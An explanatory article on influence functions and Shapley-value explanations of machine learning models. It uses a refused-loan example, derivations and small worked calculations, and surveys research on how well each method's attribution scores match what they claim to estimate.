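# Influence functions and Shapley-value explanations of machine learning models

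## Explaining an output by training examples or by input features

Influence functions and Shapley-value explanations are two methods for explaining the output of a machine learning model. An influence function estimates how one output would change if a particular example had been left out of the training data or given a different weight in training. A Shapley-value explanation uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide one output among the input features, which are the separate facts or measurements given to the model. Each method produces an *attribution*, a set of scores for how much each training example or input feature contributed to the output.

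In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare these two kinds of attribution with a third, which scores a model's internal parts, such as neurons and layers. They argue that all three use much the same techniques and differ mainly in what they attribute the output to. That difference still matters a lot to someone who wants an explanation.

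### A refused loan

Suppose a lender refuses a loan because a model estimates a high risk that the applicant will default. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a default-risk model built from the records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, with features such as age, the number of open bank accounts and the amount requested. An applicant who asks why the loan was refused could be asking which of these features raised the estimate, or which past loans in the training data did.

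An explanation of the high estimate may be about the old loans the model learned from. Some of them contributed more than others to the estimate. These might be loans to a group of borrowers with similar accounts who stopped paying, or a record that a clerk entered wrongly. To find out whether one old loan mattered, the lender could delete it from the file, retrain the model and compare the new estimate for the same applicant with the original.

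The applicant may instead want to know which personal facts moved the estimate away from the figure the model would give with no information about the applicant. Here the model is held fixed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made the same distinction. They wrote that earlier work on opaque models had mostly explained how a fixed model arrives at a prediction, whereas they wanted to explain where the model came from.

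An explanation by input features and one by training examples can both be correct and still have little in common. If the number of open accounts raised the model's estimate most, the applicant learns something about the model, but the lender still can't tell whether the model learned that pattern from thousands of sound records or from one bad batch. A list of the most influential past loans might show which, but it would be nearly useless to the applicant, who has no control over what other borrowers did.

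### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it. A simple loan model has roughly one parameter per feature, while a large neural network has billions. The *loss* measures how far the model's output is from the right answer for one example. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training examples small.

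The *gradient* of the loss on a training example gives the rate at which that loss changes with each parameter, and so shows which way the example pushes the parameters during training. At the end of an ideal training run, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. If one example is removed and training continues, the parameters shift until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. The size of the shift depends on the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Removing an example moves the parameters further in directions where the loss curves less. An influence function uses the gradient and the Hessian to estimate the shift and its effect on one output without retraining the model.

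The *query* is the single input or output that needs explaining, such as the refused application. An example's *influence score* is the estimated effect of that example on the query's loss. A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example supported whichever answer is treated as correct when computing the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's own prediction as the correct answer, so a positive score means the model would be less confident in that prediction without the example. Under this convention, an old loan with a high positive score supported the refusal.

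A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The *leave-one-out effect*, the change in the query's loss after retraining without one example, is a counterfactual about the training data. Shapley-value explanations rest on counterfactuals about information, such as what the model would have output if given the applicant's age but not the number of accounts. Most models can't run with gaps in their input, so the method needs a *value function*, a rule that assigns an output when only some features are known. Much of the dispute over Shapley explanations is about that rule.

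### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining a model without a training example can test the influence score's prediction for that example. Doing this for every training example takes too much computation for all but small models. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a check that needs less computation and tests many examples at once. It uses *rank correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that compares two orderings. The number is 1 if the orderings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

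The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing training data on a query's output. For each of many random removals, the predicted change is the sum of the removed examples' scores, and retraining on the remaining data gives the actual change. The LDS for a query is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, and a method's LDS is the average over many queries.

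If a method predicts that three separate removals will raise the query's loss by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and retraining gives rises of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the rank correlation is 0.5. Both lists rank the first removal highest but order the other two differently. Because only the order counts, a method whose predictions were all ten times too large could still score 1. The score also assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, as Park and colleagues found the vast majority of methods do, and it tests predictions about removing a sizeable share of the data. It is therefore indirect evidence about the effect of any single old loan.

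The LDS has since become a standard measure, but it has errors of its own. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trace them to three sources: random variation between training runs, randomness in the attribution method, and the limited number of removals. For a small image classifier, retraining on the same data with a new random seed produced about 3.4 times as much variance in the output as changing the data did. By their formula, averaging five runs per removal would still leave an ordinary (Pearson) correlation at about 77 percent of its noise-free value, compared with 96 and 98 percent for the two language tasks they tried. So a mediocre LDS on images may partly reflect noisy retraining, and scores from different data sets are hard to compare.

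### Where the two methods come from

Influence functions began in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few odd observations can't badly distort. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator, a rule for computing a quantity from data. The derivative shows how strongly a small amount of extra data at a given value changes the result. An ordinary average moves more the further out the added observation is, without limit. A trimmed mean, which discards the extremes before averaging, limits this effect.

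Koh and Liang applied the idea to neural networks more than forty years later. This was difficult because the calculation needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a model with many parameters, and because the theory assumes a smooth loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have. Koh and Liang used fast approximations to reduce the computation and argued from experiments that the estimates remain informative when the assumption fails. They also used the scores to debug models and find errors in data sets. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, trace the surge of work on the subject to Koh and Liang's paper, but add that its experiments covered only small networks.

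The Shapley value is older and comes from economics. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, in a paper republished online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), and showed that only one value satisfies three simple axioms. This value equals the player's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could join.

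Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the feature values of one case as players in a game and the change in the model's prediction as the sum to divide among them. They illustrated the kind of explanation they wanted with a passenger on the Titanic. The overall chance of survival was 32 percent, and a simple model gave this passenger a 67 percent chance. Being female accounted for the increase, while travelling third class lowered the predicted chance and being an adult lowered it slightly.

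Their argument for game theory rests on the example of "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time assigns no importance to either. The Shapley value considers both orders in which the values can be revealed. With neither revealed, the chance of getting 1 is three in four, since three of the four possible pairs give it. Whichever value is revealed first raises the chance to certainty and is credited with the remaining quarter, and the other gets no credit. Averaged over the two orders, each value receives one eighth. In a loan model with the same unfavorable information in two overlapping features, hiding one feature at a time could likewise miss the importance of both.

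Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its best-known name, SHAP, which now covers a family of methods and software. They noticed that six existing explanation methods had the same form, a base value plus one score per feature, and proved that only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they thought desirable for explanations of that form. In SHAP, the base value is the average prediction, and the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and that average.

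The Shapley formula can also be applied with training examples as the players instead of features. Zhang and colleagues list several methods that do this, including Data Shapley, but these methods require retraining the model for every group of examples considered. The Shapley value can therefore answer either reading of the applicant's question, though most of its use, and nearly all of the controversy, concerns features.

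### Three ways a score can fail

*The computation can be inaccurate.* The number of operations needed to form and invert the Hessian exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. An exact Shapley value generally requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Practical methods therefore approximate these quantities, and the result can be far from the exact value.

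An accurate score can still be the wrong one for the user's question. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. The *marginal* value function, which fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, gives body mass index a score of zero. The *conditional* value function, which draws the unknown features given the known ones, gives it a share of the credit because it is correlated with features the model does use. Both calculations are correct. A refused applicant who wants to know what the model responded to needs the marginal score, while an auditor who suspects that the model uses a forbidden characteristic indirectly, through features correlated with it, may learn more from the conditional one.

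Chen and colleagues then tested both kinds of score on the LendingClub model. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set the top ones to their average values one at a time, and watched the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when they used the marginal scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear model the marginal score is the change that comes from setting a feature to its average. In a second test, on simulated drug responses that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the conditional scores recovered more of the true genes. Each value function did better on the test that matched its purpose. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) challenges Chen and colleagues' conclusion that fidelity to the model is best for most applications, because the loan test already treats the model as the thing worth understanding, apart from the population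 it affects.

Influence functions have a similar problem. Deng and colleagues report that, in deep networks, influence functions approximate something other than the leave-one-out effect, so even a well-computed influence score may poorly predict how the model would change if a training example were deleted and the model retrained.

A correct score can still mislead its reader. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. Koh and Liang found that, for a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images of a 7 made the model worse at recognising a particular 7. A reader who expects images of the same digit to help would take such a score for a mistake. Similarly, an applicant who sees that the number of open accounts raised the estimate may close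 two of them and find that the estimate barely moves, because the score compared the actual number with an unknown number, not with two fewer.

An explanation's *faithfulness*, how well it matches what the model does, should be distinguished from its *plausibility*, how convincing it looks to people. Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP partly on the grounds that it agrees with human intuition, which is evidence of plausibility. Park and colleagues say that inspecting top-ranked training examples by eye is a useful sanity check but is often subjective and unreliable.

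The evidence below is sorted by which of these failures it can detect. Comparison with an exact calculation can reveal only inaccurate computation. Proofs show which questions cannot be answered with a score, however accurately it is computed. Removing data or features, and testing on cases with known answers, can reveal an inaccurate computation or a mismatched question, but often not which of the two occurred. Observations of large language models show what receives high scores, which is suggestive but can't by itself rule out any of the failures. Only experiments with people can show whether readers draw the right conclusions.

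## What an influence function estimates

An influence score is meant to approximate the leave-one-out effect using calculus. Deleting an example is an all-or-nothing change that can't be differentiated, so the derivation gives the example a weight that can vary smoothly.

### Deriving the score

Let θ be the model's parameters, L(z, θ) the loss on an example z, and J(θ) the average loss over the N training examples. Training looks for the θ that makes J smallest. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss on z, so that training minimizes

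J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The best parameters now depend on ε, so call them θ(ε). The model that the lender or laboratory actually trained is θ(0). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this condition with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes the Hessian H of the average loss, multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The second leaves the gradient of the loss on z. Rearranging gives

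dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each example already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. If the parameters kept moving at the same rate over that whole distance, they would change by

(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last step is the chain rule. For a small move, the loss on a query q changes by its own gradient times the change in the parameters, which gives the influence score:

influence of z on q = (1/N) ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

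As before, a positive score means that z helped. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that Koh and Liang's definition, which adds weight to an example, gives the opposite sign. Many papers also drop the factor 1/N, which does not change the ranking because it is the same for every example. The formula predicts that adding a second copy of an example has exactly the opposite effect of deleting it.

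Without H⁻¹, the score would only measure whether the two examples push the parameters the same way. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as the resistance of the other training points to the removal. When they left it out for their digit model, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful to the test image of a 7, including those that were harmful under the full calculation.

### The mean of 1, 2 and 9

A model with one parameter is enough to show where the formula goes wrong. If we fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2 and 9, with half the squared error, ½(θ − x)², as the loss, the best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on an observation x is θ − x, and the Hessian is 1.

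Removing the 9 from the data 1, 2 and 9 lowers the fitted mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5. The influence function estimate of this change is the gradient for the 9, 4 − 9 = −5, divided by three, or −1.67. The estimated change in the loss on a query is −1.67 times the query's gradient, which is 3 for a query at 1 and 1 for a query at 3.

| Effect of removing the 9 | Formula | Refitting |
|---|---|---|
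| Change in the fitted mean | −1.67 | −2.5 |
| Change in loss, query at 1 | −5 | −4.375 |
| Change in loss, query at 3 | −1.67 | +0.625 |

For the query at 3, even the sign is wrong. Anyone who trusted the score would conclude that the 9 had made the model worse at predicting 3, but removing the 9 moves the fit further from 3. Both predicted falls in loss are also impossible, because they are larger than the starting losses of 4.5 and 0.5, and a squared error can't go below zero.

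Two separate errors produce these numbers. The formula divides by the curvature of all three observations, but removing the 9 also removes its share of the curvature, so the predicted move is too short. The formula also treats the query's loss as a straight line. For the query at 3, the fit starts 1 above the query and ends 1.5 below it, so the loss falls and then rises. For the query at 1, the errors partly cancel, since the correct move of −2.5 combined with a straight-line loss would have predicted a change in loss of −7.5.

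Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. With a hundred 1s, a hundred 2s and a hundred 9s, the predicted change in the loss at 3 from removing a single 9 is −0.01667, and the true change is −0.01658. One observation in 300 contributes little of the curvature, and removing it moves the fit so little that the query's loss is nearly linear over that range. But if all hundred 9s are removed and their scores are added up, the original errors return in full.

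What counts as "many" examples depends on the number of parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, multiply each score by 1/(1 − h), where h, the example's leverage, is roughly its share of the curvature in the directions it affects. In the mean of three numbers, each h is 1/3, so the factor is 1.5 and −1.67 becomes exactly −2.5. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so they are small only if the examples greatly outnumber the parameters. Similarly, when Rubinstein and Hopkins used logistic regression on film reviews with 512 features, the uncorrected formula worked well on all 40,000 reviews but got worse as they removed reviews.

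### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation requires a smooth loss with a single minimum, training that reaches that minimum, and an invertible Hessian. Regularized logistic regression, a common choice for a simple loan model, meets all of these conditions, but large neural networks usually meet none.

If we replace the single number θ in the example with a sum of two parameters, a + b, the minimum is no longer unique. Setting a = 4 and b = 0 fits the data as well as 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. The loss is flat along the line that joins these solutions, so the Hessian has no inverse, and where training ends depends on where it started. These solutions all make the same predictions, but in a neural network, two sets of parameters that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions for a new applicant.

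Most training runs also stop early, to save computation or to avoid fitting noise. Suppose training on 1, 2 and 9 stops when the fit has climbed from 0 to 3. Deleting the 9 and training to the end then gives 1.5, an apparent change of −1.5. But finishing the training on all three observations would have raised the fit by 1, so the comparison mixes a change of −2.5 from the deletion with a change of +1 from longer training. Away from a minimum, the loss may also curve downwards in some directions. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) remark in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that it is then no longer obvious what the formula means.

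Influence functions also assume that deleting an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with learners whose behavior affects the data they receive later. A lender, for example, only sees repayment records for loans it granted. If an early loan had been missing, the model might have approved different people, and the later records would be different too. Retraining on the existing file without that loan doesn't capture this change.

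### Damping and the quantity it leads to

The standard fix for a Hessian without an inverse is *damping*, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. A λ of 0.01 makes almost no difference where the curvature is 1, but where it is 0.0001, the inverse drops from 10,000 to about 99, so damping mostly suppresses movement along nearly flat directions. To remove negative curvature, researchers usually also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is computed as if the model's outputs were a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. This matrix has no negative curvature with the usual losses. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the damped version always has an inverse and tends to work well in practice.

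Damping is numerically convenient, but it also changes what the formula estimates. Adding λ to the curvature has the same effect as adding a penalty to the training objective for moving away from the trained parameters. The score then estimates the effect of deleting training data when the parameters are kept close to their trained values.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the gap between influence estimates and full retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two procedures do different things. Retraining starts from scratch, whereas the formula starts from the trained model; damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values; and retraining may continue to fit a model whose training was unfinished. The other two are errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian only approximately.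 In the neural networks they tested, from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model, the differences in procedure accounted for most of the gap.

They then defined the quantity that practical influence functions do approximate, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). To compute it, start from the trained model and minimize the sum of

- the average distance between the new outputs on the training data and the trained model's outputs,
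- minus 1/N times the loss on the example to be removed,
- λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained parameters.

The distance in the first term is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The PBRF makes the model worse on one example while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. Before the removal, the trained model already minimizes this objective, even if its training had not finished, so the derivation starts from a proper minimum. If 9 is removed from the mean of 1, 2 and 9 without damping, the PBRF is 1.5, the same as refitting.

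To test the idea, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of five networks trained on handwritten digits. The correlation between the predicted changes in test loss and the changes after retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The correlation between the predicted changes and those under the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. With only 20 removals per network, a few extreme values can dominate a correlation. For one network, the correlation with the PBRF changes was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52. Still, for all five networks, the predictions correlated much more strongly with the PBRF changes than with the retraining changes.

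How reassuring this is depends on what the scores are for. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF serves most of the purposes people have for influence functions, such as finding mislabeled examples. For models that haven't finished training, they prefer it to retraining because it leaves out the effect of extra training. But a lender who wants to know how retraining without a record would change the model gets an accurate estimate of the PBRF instead. Grosse and colleagues checked their own scores against the PBRF, but say they did not examine how well it captures the training phenomena they ultimately care about. They expect it to miss large reorganizations, such as a network forming a new internal mechanism during training, because it stays close to the trained model.

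Two influence methods can disagree about which training examples mattered, even when both are computed accurately, because they can measure different quantities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used logistic regression on images of clothing, where they could compute every version of influence accurately. Ranking training examples by the inverse-Hessian response gave an order nearly uncorrelated with ranking them by the effect of one extra training step on each example. Rankings also changed a lot when they explained the query's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, instead of its loss.

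### Differentiating through the training run

*Unrolled differentiation* does not require training to reach a minimum. It treats training as a long series of small parameter updates and applies the chain rule through all of them to calculate how an example's weight affects the final parameters.

Suppose gradient descent fits the mean of 1, 2 and 9 again, starting from 0 with a step size of 0.5 and stopping after two steps. The fit moves to 2 and then to 3. In the first step, the 9 raises the fit by 1.5. The second step halves any earlier displacement, so 0.75 of that increase remains, and the 9 adds another 1.17. Its total effect is 1.92, so unrolling predicts that the run would have ended at 1.08 without the 9. Repeating the two steps with the weight of the 9 set to zero gives 0.83. Unrolling is still a straight-line approximation, but it approximates the result of the actual two-step run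 without the 9.

In this small example, the ordinary formula does no worse than unrolling. Applied at 3, it predicts a change of −2, and the true change is −2.17. Unrolling does better in models with many parameters, where the loss curves much more in some directions than in others. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a run that stops early has moved far along the steep directions and barely along the flat ones. No single example can have had much effect along the flat directions by then. Unrolling reflects this, but the undamped formula assumes a finished run and so overstates the effect. Unrolling can also distinguish stages of training, such as when a language model learns first from general text and then from a smaller set of chosen examples. An influence function treats the final parameters as optimal for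 both sets at once.

Exact unrolling, however, has to go back through every update, which takes a lot of memory or repeated computation. SOURCE, a method by Bae, Lin and colleagues, reduces this work by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. With a single segment, it is roughly the damped influence function, with λ equal to 1 divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps. A run of 100 steps of size 0.1 corresponds to a λ of 0.1, and a shorter run to a larger λ. Damping, otherwise a numerical fix, therefore also accounts for training that ended before the parameters could move far along the flat directions.

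### Influence as a change in a distribution

If gradient descent on 1, 2 and 9 continues past two steps, the effect computed by unrolling settles at −1.67, the influence function's value. Each step shrinks the accumulated effect in proportion to the curvature and adds a new contribution from the example's gradient. The effect stops changing when these two changes balance, which happens when the Hessian times the effect equals the gradient divided by N. Solving this equation for the effect gives the influence formula again.

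In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for training on random batches of data. Their proof doesn't assume a convex loss (one with no separate valleys), but the step size must shrink at a suitable rate and the run must approach a local minimum quickly enough. At a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, they expect the computed effect to grow without limit. The example must also not pull the parameters along directions in which the loss is perfectly flat. Even when these conditions hold, unrolling may include a component along the flat directions that the influence function leaves out. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, this component hardly affected the predictions, and the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training.

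The theorem improves on the old justification by dropping convexity, which was the least realistic assumption for a neural network. But it does not justify the formula for a network that stopped training far from a minimum. It also relates one derivative to another, so it does not show whether either predicts the effect of removing an example completely.

More broadly, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose treating training as a random draw. The starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so the same data set produces a distribution of possible models, and an example's influence is the change in that distribution when the example is removed. This change can involve more than the average output. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution most. The second removal shifted the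 average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

They also use this view to explain why influence functions often fail to match leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large data set barely changes the distribution, so comparing a single run with the example to a single run without it mostly measures chance. In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues instead attributed the mismatch to influence functions estimating a different quantity. Both explanations could be right, and the 2022 correlations can't separate them because each removed example had only one run of retraining from scratch.

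### One trained model or the average of many

Randomness also makes the applicant's question ambiguous. She may want to know whether an old loan affected the model that refused her, or whether it affects the models that the lender's training procedure tends to produce. The answers can differ greatly when the random seed has a large effect, as it did for the small image classifier that Vary and colleagues studied.

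In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that earlier attribution methods aimed at the average over training runs. Part of the variation between models has nothing to do with the data, so no attribution to data can predict it. They propose *single-model attribution*, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data so that training on the same examples always gives the same model. Any difference in the output then comes from the data. Their method computes the derivative through such a run exactly. Averaging the results over many seeds would describe the training procedure as a whole, but that average can't explain why one particular model refused a request.

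Researchers compute conventional influence functions from the final parameters of a single model but often compare them with the average of several retrained models. Wang and colleagues reduce this mismatch by also averaging the influence scores over models trained with different seeds. The averaged scores are more useful to a lender that retrains its model every month than to an applicant with a complaint about one model.

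Even with the randomness fixed, the derivative may not be useful. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double its effect, but Ilyas and Engstrom warn that many standard training routines don't behave this smoothly. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) gives an example of a model learning arithmetic. When a smoothing constant in the training algorithm was set to zero, the scores were not finite. A value of one millionth gave accurate predictions, but at one ten-thousandth the model no longer learned arithmetic.

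## What a Shapley value estimates

An influence function approximates a result that a lender could in principle observe, which is the model it would get by retraining without one old loan. A Shapley value is instead calculated exactly from a game, meaning a set of players and a payoff for every group of them, and it has no outside result to match. The difficult step is turning a model into a game in the first place, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

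### An average over joining orders

Let v(S) be the payoff of a group S. When player i joins the group, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the player's marginal contribution to that group. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is a weighted sum of these contributions over every group S that does not already include i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The weight is the share of the n! joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The players before i can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So φᵢ is what player i adds on average if everyone arrives in a random order. *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020) gives an equivalent procedure, which picks a group size from 0 to n − 1 at random and then picks a random group of that size for i to join.

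A simple example is the model f = x₁x₂, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output to explain is 1, which the model gives when both features are 1. With neither feature known, the average output is 0.25, because only one of the four equally likely combinations gives 1. Knowing that one feature is 1 raises the average to 0.5, and knowing that both are 1 raises it to 1. The first feature to become known therefore adds 0.25, and the second adds 0.5. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each scores the average of 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375. The scores sum to 0.75, the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.25.

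These scores do not show that the features work only in combination. The model 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5 has no interaction, but it gives the same output at this input, the same average and the same two scores. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the product model and from 1 to 0.25 in the additive model. Neither drop equals 0.375, so the score does not measure the effect of changing x₁ in either model.

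### The four axioms

Many other averages would also divide up the output. The usual argument for Shapley's is that it alone satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the payoff of all the players together, minus the payoff of no players.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
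- *Linearity*: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

These axioms leave only one answer because they fix the values in a set of simple games, and every game is a weighted sum of those (plus a constant, if the game has a nonzero value with no players). In each simple game, a group T earns one unit if all its members are present, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T are null and get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the unit equally. Linearity then determines the values in the full game. In the product example, x₁ alone adds 0.25 to the average, x₂ alone adds 0.25, and having both adds another 0.25. Each feature gets its own 0.25 and half of the shared 0.25, which again makes 0.375.

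Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value even when they are imposed only on the game in question, its subgames, and the sums and differences of these, rather than on every possible game. This makes the result more relevant to someone who wants to explain a single model.

Lundberg and Lee tried to drop symmetry, arguing that it followed from their other properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, a method that always reveals the features in the same order and credits each with what it adds. This method satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, but in the product example it gives 0.25 to the feature that comes first and 0.5 to the other. Adding symmetry back to the list fixes the problem.

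A more serious limitation is that the axioms apply to the game v, not to the model f. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If x₁ is 2 in nine cases out of ten and x₂ in only one out of ten, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats the two features identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the value further from its average should get more of the credit. Their reply seems right if the aim is to explain a departure from the average, but it also implies that symmetry in the model does not guarantee equal scores.

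The axioms also don't single out one method when they are restated for models with continuous inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the Shapley value with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from a reference input. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, the output is 216. The Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46, and integrated gradients into 180 and 36. Both methods satisfy all four restated axioms.

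### A copied feature

The choice of value function can matter far more than this. Janzing and colleagues use a model that returns one feature, f = x₁, and data in which a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁. Both are 0 half of the time and 1 otherwise, and we again want to explain the output at (1, 1).

| What is known | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
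| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of x₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

The two columns of payoffs differ only where x₂ alone is known. The marginal rule draws x₁ independently of x₂, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional rule draws x₁ given x₂, so x₁ must also be 1 and the average output rises to 1. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first gets the whole increase of 0.5, so each feature gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders.

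The model never uses x₂, but x₂ has a conditional score of 0.25. Janzing and colleagues explain that this does not violate the null-player axiom, because knowing x₂ raises the expected output and x₂ therefore contributes to the conditional game. The theorem holds for that game, but a nonzero score does not imply that the model uses the feature.

### Comparison with a baseline

The simplest value function replaces each unknown feature with its value in a single reference case, called a *baseline*. For the product model at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 0.5. A baseline of (1, 0) gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because x₁ is the same in the input and the baseline and so can't account for a difference between their outputs.

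Sundararajan and Najmi favor this approach, which they call Baseline Shapley, and prove that it is the only one to satisfy a longer list of axioms. Two of the added axioms are that the choice of units must not affect the scores, and that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Their theorem does not determine the baseline, and they see some benefit in leaving that choice open. For a refused loan, the lender could pick a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets a score of zero and only the features the applicant could change share the credit. But a lender could also choose a baseline to hide a feature it does not want to discuss.

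If no single baseline is compelling, one can draw baselines at random from the data and average the scores. For the product model with independent features, the four equally likely baselines give x₁ scores of 0.5, 0, 1 and 0. These average to 0.375, which is the marginal score computed earlier. A marginal score is therefore an average of comparisons with many baselines.

The marginal rule has two versions, which coincide only if the features are independent. One draws whole reference cases, so the unknown features stay correlated, while the other draws each unknown feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with the product model and data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. With whole cases, the average output is 0.5, so the scores at (1, 1) are 0.25 each. With separate draws, the average is 0.25 and the scores are 0.375 each. Janzing and colleagues use whole cases, and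 their argument depends on keeping the correlations among the unknown features.

They distinguish between a fact about the applicant and the number entered into the model. An applicant's income may affect their savings, or a third factor may affect both, but entering a different income changes only the income field. The marginal rule describes this kind of intervention on the input, which is why Chen and colleagues call it the interventional version. Applying it doesn't require knowing how the facts are related in the world.

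Janzing and colleagues therefore think that SHAP is defined by the wrong rule but approximated by the right one. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule but found it hard to compute, so they approximated it by assuming that the features were independent, which yields the marginal rule. Janzing and colleagues warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. One of the papers they criticize is *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) by Aas, Jullum and Løland, which set out to provide such estimates.

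The standard objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the copy example, it needs the output at (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 give identical outputs on every real case, yet their marginal scores for x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0, 0 and 0.5, and 0.25 and 0.25, respectively. This difference is useful if the lender wants to know which field the model uses. But training included no cases at (1, 0), so a flexible network's output there may be close to arbitrary.

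### Conditional scores and correlated features

The conditional rule avoids impossible inputs and gives all three of these models the same scores, 0.25 and 0.25. Each score is the average amount by which learning that fact changes the best forecast of the output, when the facts are learned in a random order.

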